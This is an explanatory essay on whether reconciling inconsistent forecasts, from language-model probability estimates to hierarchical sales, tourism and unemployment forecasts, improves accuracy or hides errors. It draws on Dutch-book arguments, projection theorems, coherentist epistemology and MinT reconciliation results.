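# Does enforcing consistency on AI predictions improve accuracy or conceal errors?

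## What consistency can and cannot show about accuracy

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will put a probability on almost any future event that a user describes. They usually answer questions one at a time, for different people, in sessions that share no memory, so their answers about related events may contradict each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that puts both the Democratic and the Republican Party's chances of winning the 2024 US presidential election at 60%. Only one party can win, so at least one figure is too high. Anyone can see this before election day, but the contradiction doesn't show which figure is wrong.

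Recent models still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models for the chance that a stock's return on the next trading day would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session, and none was fully consistent. In one case the answers were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.33%.

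A set of predictions is consistent, or coherent, if it obeys the logical and arithmetical relations between the things predicted. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, and an event cannot be more probable than another event that it implies. Likewise, a firm's regional sales must add up to its national sales. The discrepancy is the amount by which a set of figures violates such a relation. In the election example, the discrepancy is 0.2 if one of the two parties is certain to win. Reconciliation means adjusting the original predictions, called base forecasts, to remove the discrepancy.

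Accuracy, unlike consistency, is how close predictions are to what turns out to be true. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Anyone can check whether an AI's predictions are consistent as soon as it makes them, but checking their accuracy means waiting for the outcomes, sometimes for years. This is why people hope that removing contradictions will also make the predictions more accurate. However, a contradiction may be the only visible sign of an underlying fault, and removing it could hide the fault without fixing it.

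### Consistency and guaranteed bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used betting to define exactly what it means for probabilities to be consistent. He treated each stated probability as a price. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.6 must be ready to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If a model gives each party a 60% chance of winning, a bettor can sell it one ticket on the Democrats and one on the Republicans. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making a profit of at least 20 cents whoever wins. Such a combination of bets is traditionally called a Dutch book.

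De Finetti's theorem applies to probabilities stated for a finite set of events whose logical relations are known. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) presents it, no combination of bets guarantees a profit against those probabilities if and only if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them.

The first half of the proof assumes that all the numbers come from one distribution. The price of each ticket then equals its expected payout under that distribution, so every combination of bets has an expected profit of zero and none can make a profit in every case. The other half treats each possible outcome as a point whose coordinates are 0 or 1. With two parties, exactly one of which wins, the points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The consistent forecasts are the weighted averages of these points, which form the straight line between them. Any forecast off that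 line lies on one side of it, and the direction from the line to the forecast gives the stakes of a combination of bets that wins in every case. With more events, the line becomes a many-sided solid and the same argument works.

The arbitrage profit, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, is therefore a natural measure of inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar show that it is also the smallest amount that each forecast must be allowed to move for all of them to become consistent. In the election example, the bettor makes 0.2 on a total stake of 2, or 0.1 per unit, and each forecast has to move by 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5.

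Consistency does not depend on outcomes. A forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, but will lose a lot of money. Connecting consistency to accuracy requires a further result.

### Why the nearest consistent forecast scores better

De Finetti found that connection too, for squared error, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives a self-contained proof of a general version. For any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. A set that is already consistent has no such replacement. The theorem holds for the Brier score and every other "proper" scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

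For squared error the better forecast is easy to find: it is the nearest consistent one. Replacing a set of figures by the nearest consistent set is called projection. Write p for the list of base forecasts, q for its projection and y for the list of outcomes, and let |p − y|² stand for the sum of the squared differences. Then

|p − y|² ≥ |p − q|² + |q − y|²

The left side is the total squared error of the base forecasts. The middle term is the squared distance that projection moved them, and the last term is the total squared error after projection. The middle term is above zero whenever the base forecasts were inconsistent, so in that case projection reduces the total squared error, whatever y turns out to be.

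The reason is the geometry of the triangle with corners p, q and y. Both q and y are in the set of consistent forecasts, which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Since q is the point in the set nearest to p, moving from q towards y cannot bring us closer to p. If the angle at q were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards y would do so. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

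Suppose either the Democrats or the Republicans must win. Projection moves the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 to the nearest pair that adds up to one, 0.5 and 0.5. Whichever party wins, the total squared error falls from 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The reduction of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.1² + 0.1².

The gain equals the squared distance moved whenever the relation is a linear equation, such as two probabilities adding up to one, because the angle at q is then exactly a right angle. Relations that set only an upper or lower limit can produce a larger gain. Predd and colleagues use forecasts of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for another event that the first implies. For example, the first could be a hurricane striking Florida this year and the second a hurricane striking the United States this year. The nearest consistent pair is 0.75 and 0.75, and the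 squared distance moved is 0.08.

| What happens | Total squared error at 0.95 and 0.55 | Total squared error at 0.75 and 0.75 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hurricane strikes Florida | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| A hurricane strikes the United States but not Florida | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| No hurricane strikes the United States | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.080 |

The inequality also holds if y stands for the true chances of the events rather than zeros and ones for their outcomes, because true chances are consistent. If the Democrats really had an 80% chance and the Republicans 20%, projection would bring the forecasts closer to those figures, reducing the squared distance from 0.20 to 0.18.

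### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error of each forecast. If the Democrats win, lowering their forecast from 0.6 to 0.5 raises its squared error from 0.16 to 0.25, while the squared error of the Republican forecast falls by slightly more, from 0.36 to 0.25. A reader who wanted only the Democratic forecast now has a worse one, and nobody could have known in advance which forecast would get worse. Someone with reason to trust one forecast more than the other can weight them by reliability, so that the less trusted one moves further. The guarantee then covers the weighted total.

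The theorem also requires the relation to be true. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 0.3 chance each because a strong independent is running, and someone reconciles these forecasts by assuming that one of the two parties must win. Both forecasts rise to 0.5. If the independent wins, their total squared error rises from 0.18 to 0.50. The theorem does not apply here because the reconciliation ruled out the actual outcome.

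Two questions can look like opposites and yet have different deadlines or define a key word differently. Forecasts that fail to add up to one may then be correct, and adjusting them to do so would make them less accurate. Such mismatches are easy to introduce when a computer writes the questions. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to generate sets of logically related forecasting questions, and had to add a check to discard sets that lacked the intended structure, such as pairs in which the second question was not truly the negation of the first.

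Even where the relation holds, the gain is often tiny because it is the square of a number that is usually small. Reconciling two forecasts of 0.51 for rival parties yields a gain of 0.0002. In the tests by Andrews and Sarkar, the most consistent model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, had an average arbitrage profit of about 0.002 per unit staked. A set of forecasts with that profit can be made consistent without moving any of them by more than 0.002, so the guaranteed improvement in its Brier score is at most 0.002², or 0.000004. By comparison, the fifteen models all had Brier scores of around 0.2, though much of that is due to chance, which no forecaster could remove. Reconciliation can help most when forecasters contradict themselves badly. The least consistent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of about 0.2, so by the same reasoning its guaranteed improvement is at most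 about 0.04, which would be substantial.

Enforcing consistency cannot improve forecasts that are already consistent but wrong. If a model gives the Democrats 0.9 and the Republicans 0.1, the forecasts add up to one, so moving them to the nearest consistent pair changes nothing. If the Republicans then win, the total squared error is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, about three times that of the model that gave both parties 60%. No rule of logic makes 0.5 and 0.5 a better forecast than 0.9 and 0.1, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of the election. By the theorem of Predd and colleagues, neither pair does at least as well as the other in every outcome.

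For this reason Andrews does not recommend training a model on consistency alone. A model can be well calibrated, so that events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and still contradict itself, or be consistent but badly calibrated. He proposes using the arbitrage profit to measure models and to supplement other training signals.

### Visible and invisible error

The two-party example allows an exact division of the error into a part that shows before the election and a part that does not. Call the errors of the two forecasts d for the Democrats and r for the Republicans, each being the forecast minus the outcome. The outcomes add up to one, so d + r equals the sum of the forecasts minus one. That is the discrepancy, and anyone can work it out on the day the forecasts appear. The difference d − r remains unknown until the votes are in. The total squared error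 is made up of the two:

d² + r² = ½(d + r)² + ½(d − r)²

Suppose the forecasts give the Democrat and the Republican each a 0.6 chance of winning, and the Democrat wins. The errors are d = −0.4 and r = 0.6, for a total squared error of 0.52. Of that, 0.02 is visible because the forecasts don't sum to 1, and the other 0.50 is invisible. Projection changes both forecasts to 0.5, which removes the visible part and leaves the invisible part unchanged. If the forecasts are instead 0.9 for the Democrat and 0.1 for the Republican, and the Republican wins, the total squared error is 1.62 and all of it is invisible.

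The same division applies to any number of figures linked by linear equations. If a firm forecasts sales in ten regions and also the national total, it has eleven figures and one equation. Errors can vary in eleven independent directions, only one of which violates the equation. If the errors in the eleven figures were unrelated and of similar size, reconciliation would remove one eleventh of the total squared error on average. Adding equations, for example by also breaking down the same sales by product, makes more of the error detectable.

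Errors in practice are seldom unrelated, and related predictions often share an error that leaves them consistent with each other. If a firm overestimates demand by 10% everywhere, its regional and national forecasts are all 10% too high, and the regional forecasts still add up to the national total. If a language model relies on a poll that overstates Democratic support by five points, it may give the Democrats five points too many and the Republicans five too few, and the sum is still 100%. Comparing such figures with one another cannot reveal the error, so finding it requires outside information, such as the outcome or a forecast with a different basis.

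Reconciliation can hide a gross error, meaning one large fault in a single figure, even while it makes the forecasts more accurate overall. Suppose the true chances are 0.7 for the Democrats and 0.3 for the Republicans, and a model gets the first right but mistakenly gives the Republicans 0.5. The forecasts add up to 1.2, a discrepancy of 0.2. Projection takes 0.1 off each, leaving 0.6 and 0.4. The total squared distance from the true chances falls from 0.04 to 0.02, as the theorem requires. But both forecasts are now off by 0.1, including the one that was correct, and the discrepancy that might have led someone to look for the mistake is gone. Recording the discrepancy before adjusting the forecasts takes almost no effort and keeps the evidence that something was wrong.

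### When agreement is evidence

Consistency can be evidence of accuracy when no adjustment has produced it. Suppose two witnesses answer a yes/no question, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right 64/68 = 94% of the time. If one witness always copies the other, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence. If one copies the other in half of all cases and they answer independently in the rest, they are right 86% of the time when they agree.

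Agreement between forecasts is evidence of accuracy only if they could have disagreed. Forecasts that different people made separately, with different information, could have conflicted, so their agreement offers some reassurance. Forecasts that someone has reconciled will agree whether they are right or wrong. Similarly, a model trained to pass a particular consistency test may pass it only because of that training. Passing a held-out consistency test, one that was not used to train the model or reconcile the forecasts, is still some evidence of accuracy because failure was possible.

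It is doubtful how far separate answers from one language model can be treated as independent evidence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B the same questions five times, 95% of its answers were identical all five times, so the repeated answers should not count as independent confirmation. When they put all fourteen questions about a stock in a single query instead of asking them one by one, the inconsistency fell almost to the level of rounding error. With every question in the query, the model could fit its answers together, as witnesses can when they confer before testifying. The answers may also have become more accurate, but their agreement is not evidence that they did.

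Philosophers have argued for decades over when agreement points to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that "coherence" in this debate means how strongly a set of statements support one another, not whether a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. The problem about evidence is the same, however. C. I. Lewis illustrated it in 1946 with several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may count for little, but together they can make the story highly probable, because witnesses giving false reports could tell so many different stories that they would be unlikely to tell the same one.

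A simple calculation supports Lewis. Suppose that a claim has a 5% chance of being true before any witness speaks, and that each witness affirms it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One affirming witness raises its probability to 17%, two to 46%, three to 77% and four to 93%. The number of possible stories, which Lewis also remarked on, matters too. If the two witnesses who are right 80% of the time had ten equally likely wrong answers to choose from instead of one, they would seldom make the same mistake, and they would be right more than 99% of the time when they agreed.

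Lewis thought that each witness must have some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour, who in the 1980s defended the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, replied that the witnesses only needed to be independent. Michael Huemer showed in 1997, and Erik Olsson showed more generally in 2002, that Lewis was right on the usual probabilistic reading of the two positions. If a report alone leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the report is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. The same holds for several independent reports of that kind taken together, so their agreement is no evidence for the claim. For example, two witnesses who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will agree half the time, and their shared answer will be right in half of those cases.

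*Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, by Bovens and Hartmann, argues that for coherence to make a story more believable, its sources must be independent and partially reliable, meaning better than a coin toss but not infallible. In their example of a murder inquiry, one source reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together, but this should not make the story more believable if the sources had a chance to "put their heads together and concoct a coherent story", or if all of them saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair from it. Reconciled forecasts are like the sources who conferred, while forecasts with a common error are like the sources who all reasoned from the jacket. The second problem is harder to spot because each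 source may sincerely believe that the report is their own.

Even when sources are independent and partially reliable, and all else is equal, no informative measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is also the more probable. Bovens and Hartmann proved this in 2003 and Olsson in 2005, in what philosophers call the impossibility theorems. Bovens and Hartmann's proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines it, uses two sets of three statements. One set is more probable if the sources are not very reliable, and the other is more probable if they are very reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is the less probable of the two at some level of reliability.

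Defenders of coherence accept the theorems but dispute what follows from them. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, argues that coherentists never had to deny that individual witnesses have some credibility. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, goes further. He argues that reports have to be relevant for their agreement to count, but that people need not have given them any weight before noticing that they agree. His example is a snake in his house. He saw an odd shadow one night and thought nothing of it. His two-year-old then said something like "snake", and some days later his six-year-old said it too. Both children often played make-believe, and no single one of these events changed his mind. Together they did, and a search turned up the snake. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure of coherence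 that tracks truth better than its rivals. They hold that coherence never guarantees truth but is probably the best guide when more direct evidence is lacking.

Long-range forecasting fits that description, since direct evidence may be years away, and the coherentists are right that agreement among forecasters of unknown quality can be a reason to start trusting them. But Poston's argument, like Lewis's, concerns independent reports, and answers from the same model, trained on the same data, are far from independent. Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two forecasts violate a relation that holds, at least one of them is wrong, however reliable the sources are and whether or not they are independent.

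## Sales, tourism and energy forecasts that must add up

Businesses and governments often need forecasts at several levels of detail. A supermarket chain, for example, forecasts next month's sales for each shop, each region and the whole country. Forecasters call such nested figures a hierarchy. Usually a separate statistical model forecasts each figure from its own past values alone, so the regional forecasts rarely add up to the national one.

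Hierarchies are a good test of whether consistency improves accuracy, because the relations between the figures are exact and the true figures arrive within days or months. One widely used dataset records how many nights Australians spend away from home on trips within the country. The version in *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) has 112 monthly series: 77 regions, 27 zones, seven states and territories, and the national total.

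### Forecasting from the bottom or from the top

The simplest way to get consistent forecasts is to forecast only one level. Bottom-up forecasting predicts the most detailed series and adds them up. Top-down forecasting predicts only the total and divides it among the parts, usually in proportion to their past shares.

Suppose a firm sells in two regions. Its base forecasts are 100 for total sales, 70 for the first region and 50 for the second. Actual sales turn out to be 120, 70 and 50, so only the forecast for the total was wrong, and the summed squared error is 20² = 400. Bottom-up forecasting replaces the 100 with 70 + 50 = 120, which makes all three forecasts correct. Top-down forecasting keeps the 100 and divides it in proportion to past sales. If that proportion was 7 to 5, the regional forecasts become 58.3 and 41.7, and the summed squared error rises to 606.

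The firm can't know beforehand which level's forecasts are right, and each method discards those from the other level. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) points out that detailed series are often noisier than totals and so harder to forecast. Top-down forecasting ignores differences between regions' prospects. In one comparison in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025), it raised the mean absolute error of state-level forecasts by 51% on average.

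### Minimum-trace reconciliation

In *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (2011), Hyndman, Ahmed and colleagues proposed using all the forecasts. A firm first forecasts every series separately, then adjusts the whole set until it adds up. If nobody knows which forecasts are more reliable, the natural choice is to weight them equally, which means moving to the nearest consistent set. In the example, the regional forecasts add up to 20 more than the national one. Equal weights raise the national forecast by 6.7, to 106.7, and lower each regional forecast by 6.7, to 63.3 and 43.3.

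The summed squared error falls from 400 to 267, as the projection guarantee requires. But only the national forecast improves. Both regional forecasts were exactly right and are now 6.7 too low.

A firm that has kept its old forecasts can do better, because it can see how large the errors at each level have been. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, showed how to choose the best weights from this information. Their method, known as MinT, is now the standard one. It computes

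reconciled forecasts = S G ŷ, where G = (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹ S′W⁻¹

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ŷ is the column of base forecasts, here 100, 70 and 50.
- S is the summing matrix, which turns figures for the bottom level into figures for every level. With two regions its rows are (1, 1) for the total, (1, 0) for the first region and (0, 1) for the second.
- W is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. Its diagonal holds the error variance of each forecast, and the other entries show how far the errors of two forecasts tend to move together.
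- G turns the base forecasts for all levels into new forecasts for the bottom level.
- The mark ′ means swapping the rows and columns of a matrix, and ⁻¹ means taking its inverse.

Multiplying by S at the end guarantees that the forecasts add up, whatever G is. The formula for G gives the smallest sum of error variances among methods that introduce no bias. This sum is the "trace" of the covariance matrix of the reconciled forecasts' errors, which gives the method its name.

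Suppose past errors were uncorrelated, with a variance of 8 for the national forecast and 1 for each regional forecast. The rows of G are then (0.1, 0.9, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0.9). The new forecasts are 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 50 = 68 for the first region and 48 for the second, so the total is 116. The summed squared error is 4² + 2² + 2² = 24, compared with 267 under equal weights.

When the errors are unrelated, the method simplifies to dividing the discrepancy among the forecasts in proportion to their error variances. The variances sum to 10, so the national forecast changes by eight tenths of the 20, or 16, and each regional forecast by one tenth, or 2.

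The weights can also increase error. If the firm wrongly assumed variances of 1 for the national forecast and 8 for each region, it would change the good regional forecasts most, ending up with 101.2 nationally and 60.6 and 40.6 for the regions. The summed squared error would be 531, which is higher than if the firm had left the forecasts inconsistent. The projection guarantee still holds for error weighted by the mistaken variances, but it doesn't prevent this increase in unweighted error.

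Now suppose every forecast is 20% too high, at 144 for the country, 84 for the first region and 60 for the second. These figures add up, so MinT leaves them unchanged, whatever the weights. The summed squared error is 24² + 14² + 10² = 872, more than twice that of the original inconsistent forecasts.

### What the theorems guarantee

*Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) proved that MinT reduces the expected squared error of every series or leaves it unchanged. This result is stronger than the projection guarantee because it covers each series, not just the total error, but weaker because it holds only on average, not in every outcome. It assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased and that the person reconciling them knows the true covariance matrix W.

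If the variances of 8, 1 and 1 are correct, the expected squared errors in the two-region example are as follows.

| Forecast | Base | Equal weights | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Each region | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum of all three | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.4 |

Equal weights improve the sum but make the regional forecasts worse on average. MinT improves all three.

Both assumptions are demanding. Nguyen and colleagues explain that unbiasedness here means a forecast's error can't be predicted from any of the past data in the hierarchy, which is a stricter requirement than being right on average. A model that uses only one region's history will normally fail this test, since other regions' histories usually contain useful information. Nearly all studies of reconciliation use such models.

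The requirement to introduce no bias also explains why MinT can't help with forecasts that are all 20% too high. A method that meets this requirement can't change forecasts that already add up. Wickramasuriya therefore dropped the requirement and proved that the best method then has an expected squared error no higher than MinT's for any series. Such a method can change forecasts that already add up.

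In practice, this freedom can make forecasts less accurate, because there is more to estimate. One set of simulations used 43 series with 100 past observations of each, and errors that tended to move in the same direction. The unrestricted method reduced the squared error by 88% on the data used to fit it but raised the error by 9% on new data, while MinT lowered the error on new data by 17%. When some errors moved together and others in opposite directions, the two methods did about equally well on new data.

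Some forecasts must satisfy a relation other than a sum. Revenue, for example, is price times quantity, so the consistent forecasts form a curved surface instead of a flat one. In *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) proved that moving a forecast to the nearest point on such a surface always reduces the total squared error if the surface curves the same way everywhere and bends away from the forecast. There is no such guarantee if it bends towards the forecast.

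Good forecasts may well lie on the wrong side. Suppose a planned solar farm will be a square with sides of either 1 or 3 kilometres, each equally likely, so its area will be 1 or 9 square kilometres. The forecasts with the lowest expected squared error are the averages, 2 for the side and 5 for the area, but these are inconsistent because a square with sides of 2 has an area of 4. The nearest consistent pair is about 2.22 and 4.95. Moving to it makes the forecasts slightly worse in both cases, raising the total squared error from 17 to 17.10 if the farm is small and to 17.01 if it is large.

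Nespoli and colleagues use the same kind of curve to show this more generally. The average of a set of squared numbers is never below the square of the numbers' average, so averages like these never fall on the side where the guarantee applies. For such cases, they propose sampling plausible outcomes to estimate how likely reconciliation is to help. In their experiments, using this estimate to decide case by case whether to reconcile reduced the error.

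### Results for electricity, unemployment and tourism

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation*, compared methods on two Australian datasets. The first has 23 series of daily electricity generation by energy source, from June 2019 to June 2020, which they forecast one to seven days ahead. The second has 63 monthly series of unemployment from January 2010 to July 2023, divided by state and by how long people had been looking for work. They forecast these one to twelve months ahead, as Nguyen and colleagues did for the tourism data. The base forecasts for all three datasets came from ARIMA models, standard models that extrapolate each series from its own past.

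The table shows the percentage change in error from the base forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. Error is measured as root mean squared error for electricity and unemployment, and as mean squared error for tourism. Small percentage changes are about twice as large in mean squared error as in root mean squared error.

| Data and level | Bottom-up | Equal weights | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|
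| Electricity: total | +28.8 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Electricity: renewable or not | +5.0 | −2.0 | −4.3 |
| Electricity: energy category | −0.9 | −3.2 | −7.5 |
| Electricity: detailed source | 0.0 | −0.2 | −2.7 |
| Unemployment: total | +70.7 | +10.5 | +28.8 |
| Unemployment: length of search | −8.5 | −23.6 | −23.2 |
| Unemployment: state | +19.0 | −5.4 | −5.2 |
| Unemployment: search by state | 0.0 | −8.8 | −10.4 |
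| Tourism: national | +59.1 | +0.7 | +16.1 |
| Tourism: states | +22.5 | −4.5 | +0.4 |
| Tourism: zones | +4.0 | −6.8 | −7.2 |
| Tourism: regions | 0.0 | −4.8 | −5.7 |

Bottom-up forecasts are perfectly consistent, yet for the totals they were much less accurate than the inconsistent forecasts they replaced.

MinT improved the electricity forecasts at every level, with an overall gain of 4.2%. For unemployment and tourism, it made the detailed forecasts better and the totals considerably worse. Over all series, it lowered the error by only 0.4% for unemployment and raised the mean squared error by 6.0% for tourism. Equal weights, which don't depend on past errors, did better, lowering the error by 7.6% for unemployment and 2.4% for tourism. Every reconciliation method that Li and colleagues tried, including their own, made the forecast of total unemployment worse, so a government that cared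 mainly about that number would have done better to keep the original forecast.

In *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization*, Angam, Beretta and colleagues (2023) report much larger gains for the drug company GSK. They forecast monthly vaccine sales in 29 series on three levels, and measured the error relative to the typical change from one month to the next. For the period before the COVID-19 pandemic, MinT reduced the error in all 29 series. For 2020 and 2021, it reduced the error in 27 but raised it from 1.52 to 2.45 for one product and from 1.22 to 1.44 for another.

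The table reporting these results may contain mistakes. It gives forecast errors to four decimal places, yet for 14 of the 16 products at the lowest level, the pre-pandemic errors before and after MinT differ by an exact multiple of 0.1. Calculated errors would hardly ever do this by chance.

### Why the weights go wrong

MinT is optimal only with the true covariance matrix, which forecasters have to estimate. The number of entries in the matrix grows with the square of the number of series. Steinmeister and Pauly studied a hierarchy of 110 series of semiconductor sales, which meant estimating more than 6,000 variances and covariances. In the most extreme case, they had only 24 observations of each series.

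The usual remedy is to keep the estimated variances and shrink the covariances towards zero. The MinT results in the table use this approach. Steinmeister and Pauly found in simulations that it works fairly well even for short series, although splitting the hierarchy into small pieces and reconciling them in turn was often better. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026) reports simulations in which most methods improved on the base forecasts, but those that used the full sample covariance matrix without shrinkage often increased the error by more than 10%.

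Shrinking the covariances has a drawback when the errors are related. Suppose 48 detailed forecasts each have an error variance of 1. The error of their sum has a variance of 48 if their errors are unrelated, but 48² = 2,304 if they all make the same error. A method that underestimates how related the errors are will give the sum too much weight and pull a good national forecast towards it.

This probably explains part of what happened with the unemployment data, which have 48 series at the bottom level. Li and colleagues also tried an estimate of the covariance matrix that allows for one error common to all series. With it, the error of the total rose by 13% instead of 29%, and the overall gain increased from 0.4% to 9.0%.

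Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026) note in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* that the matrix is even harder to estimate for forecasts several months ahead. They prefer to penalise discrepancies while fitting the models instead of removing them afterwards. The penalty makes large discrepancies unlikely but lets small ones remain, and users can set the model to prioritise the level that matters most for their decisions.

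### Reconciliation as a way of combining forecasts

Forecasters have known since the 1960s that averaging several forecasts of the same quantity often gives a more accurate one. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights. If the errors are unrelated, each forecast should be weighted in inverse proportion to its error variance.

Even if the firm forecasts each quantity only once, it can derive other forecasts of that quantity from the rest of the hierarchy. In the two-region example, the direct forecast for the first region is 70. Subtracting the second region's forecast from the national one gives an indirect forecast of 100 − 50 = 50. The direct forecast has an error variance of 1 and the indirect one has a variance of 8 + 1 = 9, so the best weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The combined forecast is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68.

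The other two figures combine forecasts in the same way. For the second region, the direct forecast of 50 and the indirect forecast of 30 give 48. For the country, the direct forecast of 100 has a variance of 8 and the sum of the regional forecasts, 120, has a variance of 2, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the result is 116.

These are exactly the MinT forecasts. Li and colleagues proved that in any hierarchy, MinT is the same as combining the direct and indirect forecasts of each bottom-level series with Bates and Granger's weights, then adding up the results. Equal weights also combine direct and indirect forecasts. In the two-region case, each direct forecast gets a weight of two thirds and the indirect one gets a third.

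Consistency plays some part in the gains, since the indirect forecast exists only because regional sales must add up to national sales. As a second estimate, that forecast helps only if it adds new information, so the gain should depend on how much the information behind the forecasts differs.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two series and their total. The same hidden factor influenced both series, and they used the true parameters of the process so that estimation errors could not affect the result. When each forecast used only the past of its own series, the summed mean squared error was 8.600. Reconciling the forecasts with equal weights reduced it to 8.583, and MinT reduced it to 8.569, an improvement of less than half a percent.

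Then they let one forecaster know the hidden factor in advance, much as a finance ministry might know the schedule of government payments when it forecasts public spending. The error of the base forecasts was now 7.776. Equal weights reduced it only to 7.508, but MinT reduced it to 4.343, close to the theoretical minimum of 4. The three series were related in the same way in both simulations, but in the second, one forecaster had information that the others lacked, and MinT's weights used it to improve the other forecasts.

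Forecasts can also fail to add up because they are based on different information. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if every forecast were the best possible given the same information, the forecasts would add up without adjustment, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A discrepancy therefore shows that the forecasters had different information or that some of them did not use it well.

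### Improving forecasts that already add up

If combining information improves forecasts, there is no reason to do it only when they contradict each other. But MinT uses only the discrepancies between forecasts, as Nguyen and colleagues show by rewriting its formula. For each bottom-level series, MinT in effect regresses past forecast errors on past discrepancies, multiplies the current discrepancies by the resulting coefficients, and adds the result to the base forecast. It therefore makes no correction when the forecasts already add up.

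They propose an alternative called information combination, which predicts each series from all the base forecasts instead of from the discrepancies. For the firm whose forecasts are always 20% too high, a regression of past sales on past forecasts would show that sales are five sixths of the forecast. Multiplying 144, 84 and 60 by five sixths gives the correct figures of 120, 70 and 50, whereas MinT would have left the forecasts unchanged.

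The new forecasts add up without further adjustment. Past regional sales added up to the national total, and least squares is linear in the quantity it predicts. So if every regression uses the same predictors, the coefficients for the national total are the sums of the regional ones, and the forecasts add up too. Consistency is a by-product of the method, and the improvement comes from comparing old forecasts with what happened.

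In the simulation with advance knowledge, information combination reached 3.952, the theoretical minimum apart from sampling noise. Real data are harder, since the tourism hierarchy has 112 forecasts to use as predictors and the first regressions had only 120 months of data. Ordinary regression had a mean squared error more than four times that of the base forecasts, so the researchers used versions of regression that keep the coefficients small.

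The best of these reduced the mean squared error by 9.9% over all series, 14.1% for the regions and 6.3% for the national total, whereas MinT had increased the national error by 16.1%. But picking the best version after seeing the results overstates the method's benefit. The six versions in the main comparison reduced the overall error by 1.1% to 9.9%, and four of them made the national forecast worse. With a different type of base forecast, all six improved the national forecast, by 2.6% to 7.5%, while MinT made it 10.4% worse.

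Information combination also needs a long record of forecasts and outcomes, whereas equal weights need none, and it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. If the firm had already fixed the fault that made its forecasts 20% too high, the learned correction would turn accurate forecasts of 120, 70 and 50 into 100, 58.3 and 41.7. These would still add up, but each would be about 17% too low.

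## Balancing the national accounts

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a given period, is an estimate that statisticians piece together from surveys, tax returns and other records. They can only compare it with other estimates, whereas a firm that reconciles its sales forecasts soon learns what it actually sold.

Statisticians can measure GDP in three ways. The expenditure approach adds up what households, businesses, governments and foreign buyers spend on finished products, and subtracts imports. The income approach adds up wages, profits and taxes on production. The output approach takes the value of what each industry produces and subtracts what it bought from other industries. Suppose a farmer sells wheat for $1 to a baker, who sells the bread for $3. Customers spend $3, the farmer earns $1 and the baker earns $2, and their industries add $1 and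 $2 of value, so all three approaches give $3. The same must hold for a whole economy, because whatever buyers spend on its products becomes income for someone who helped to make them.

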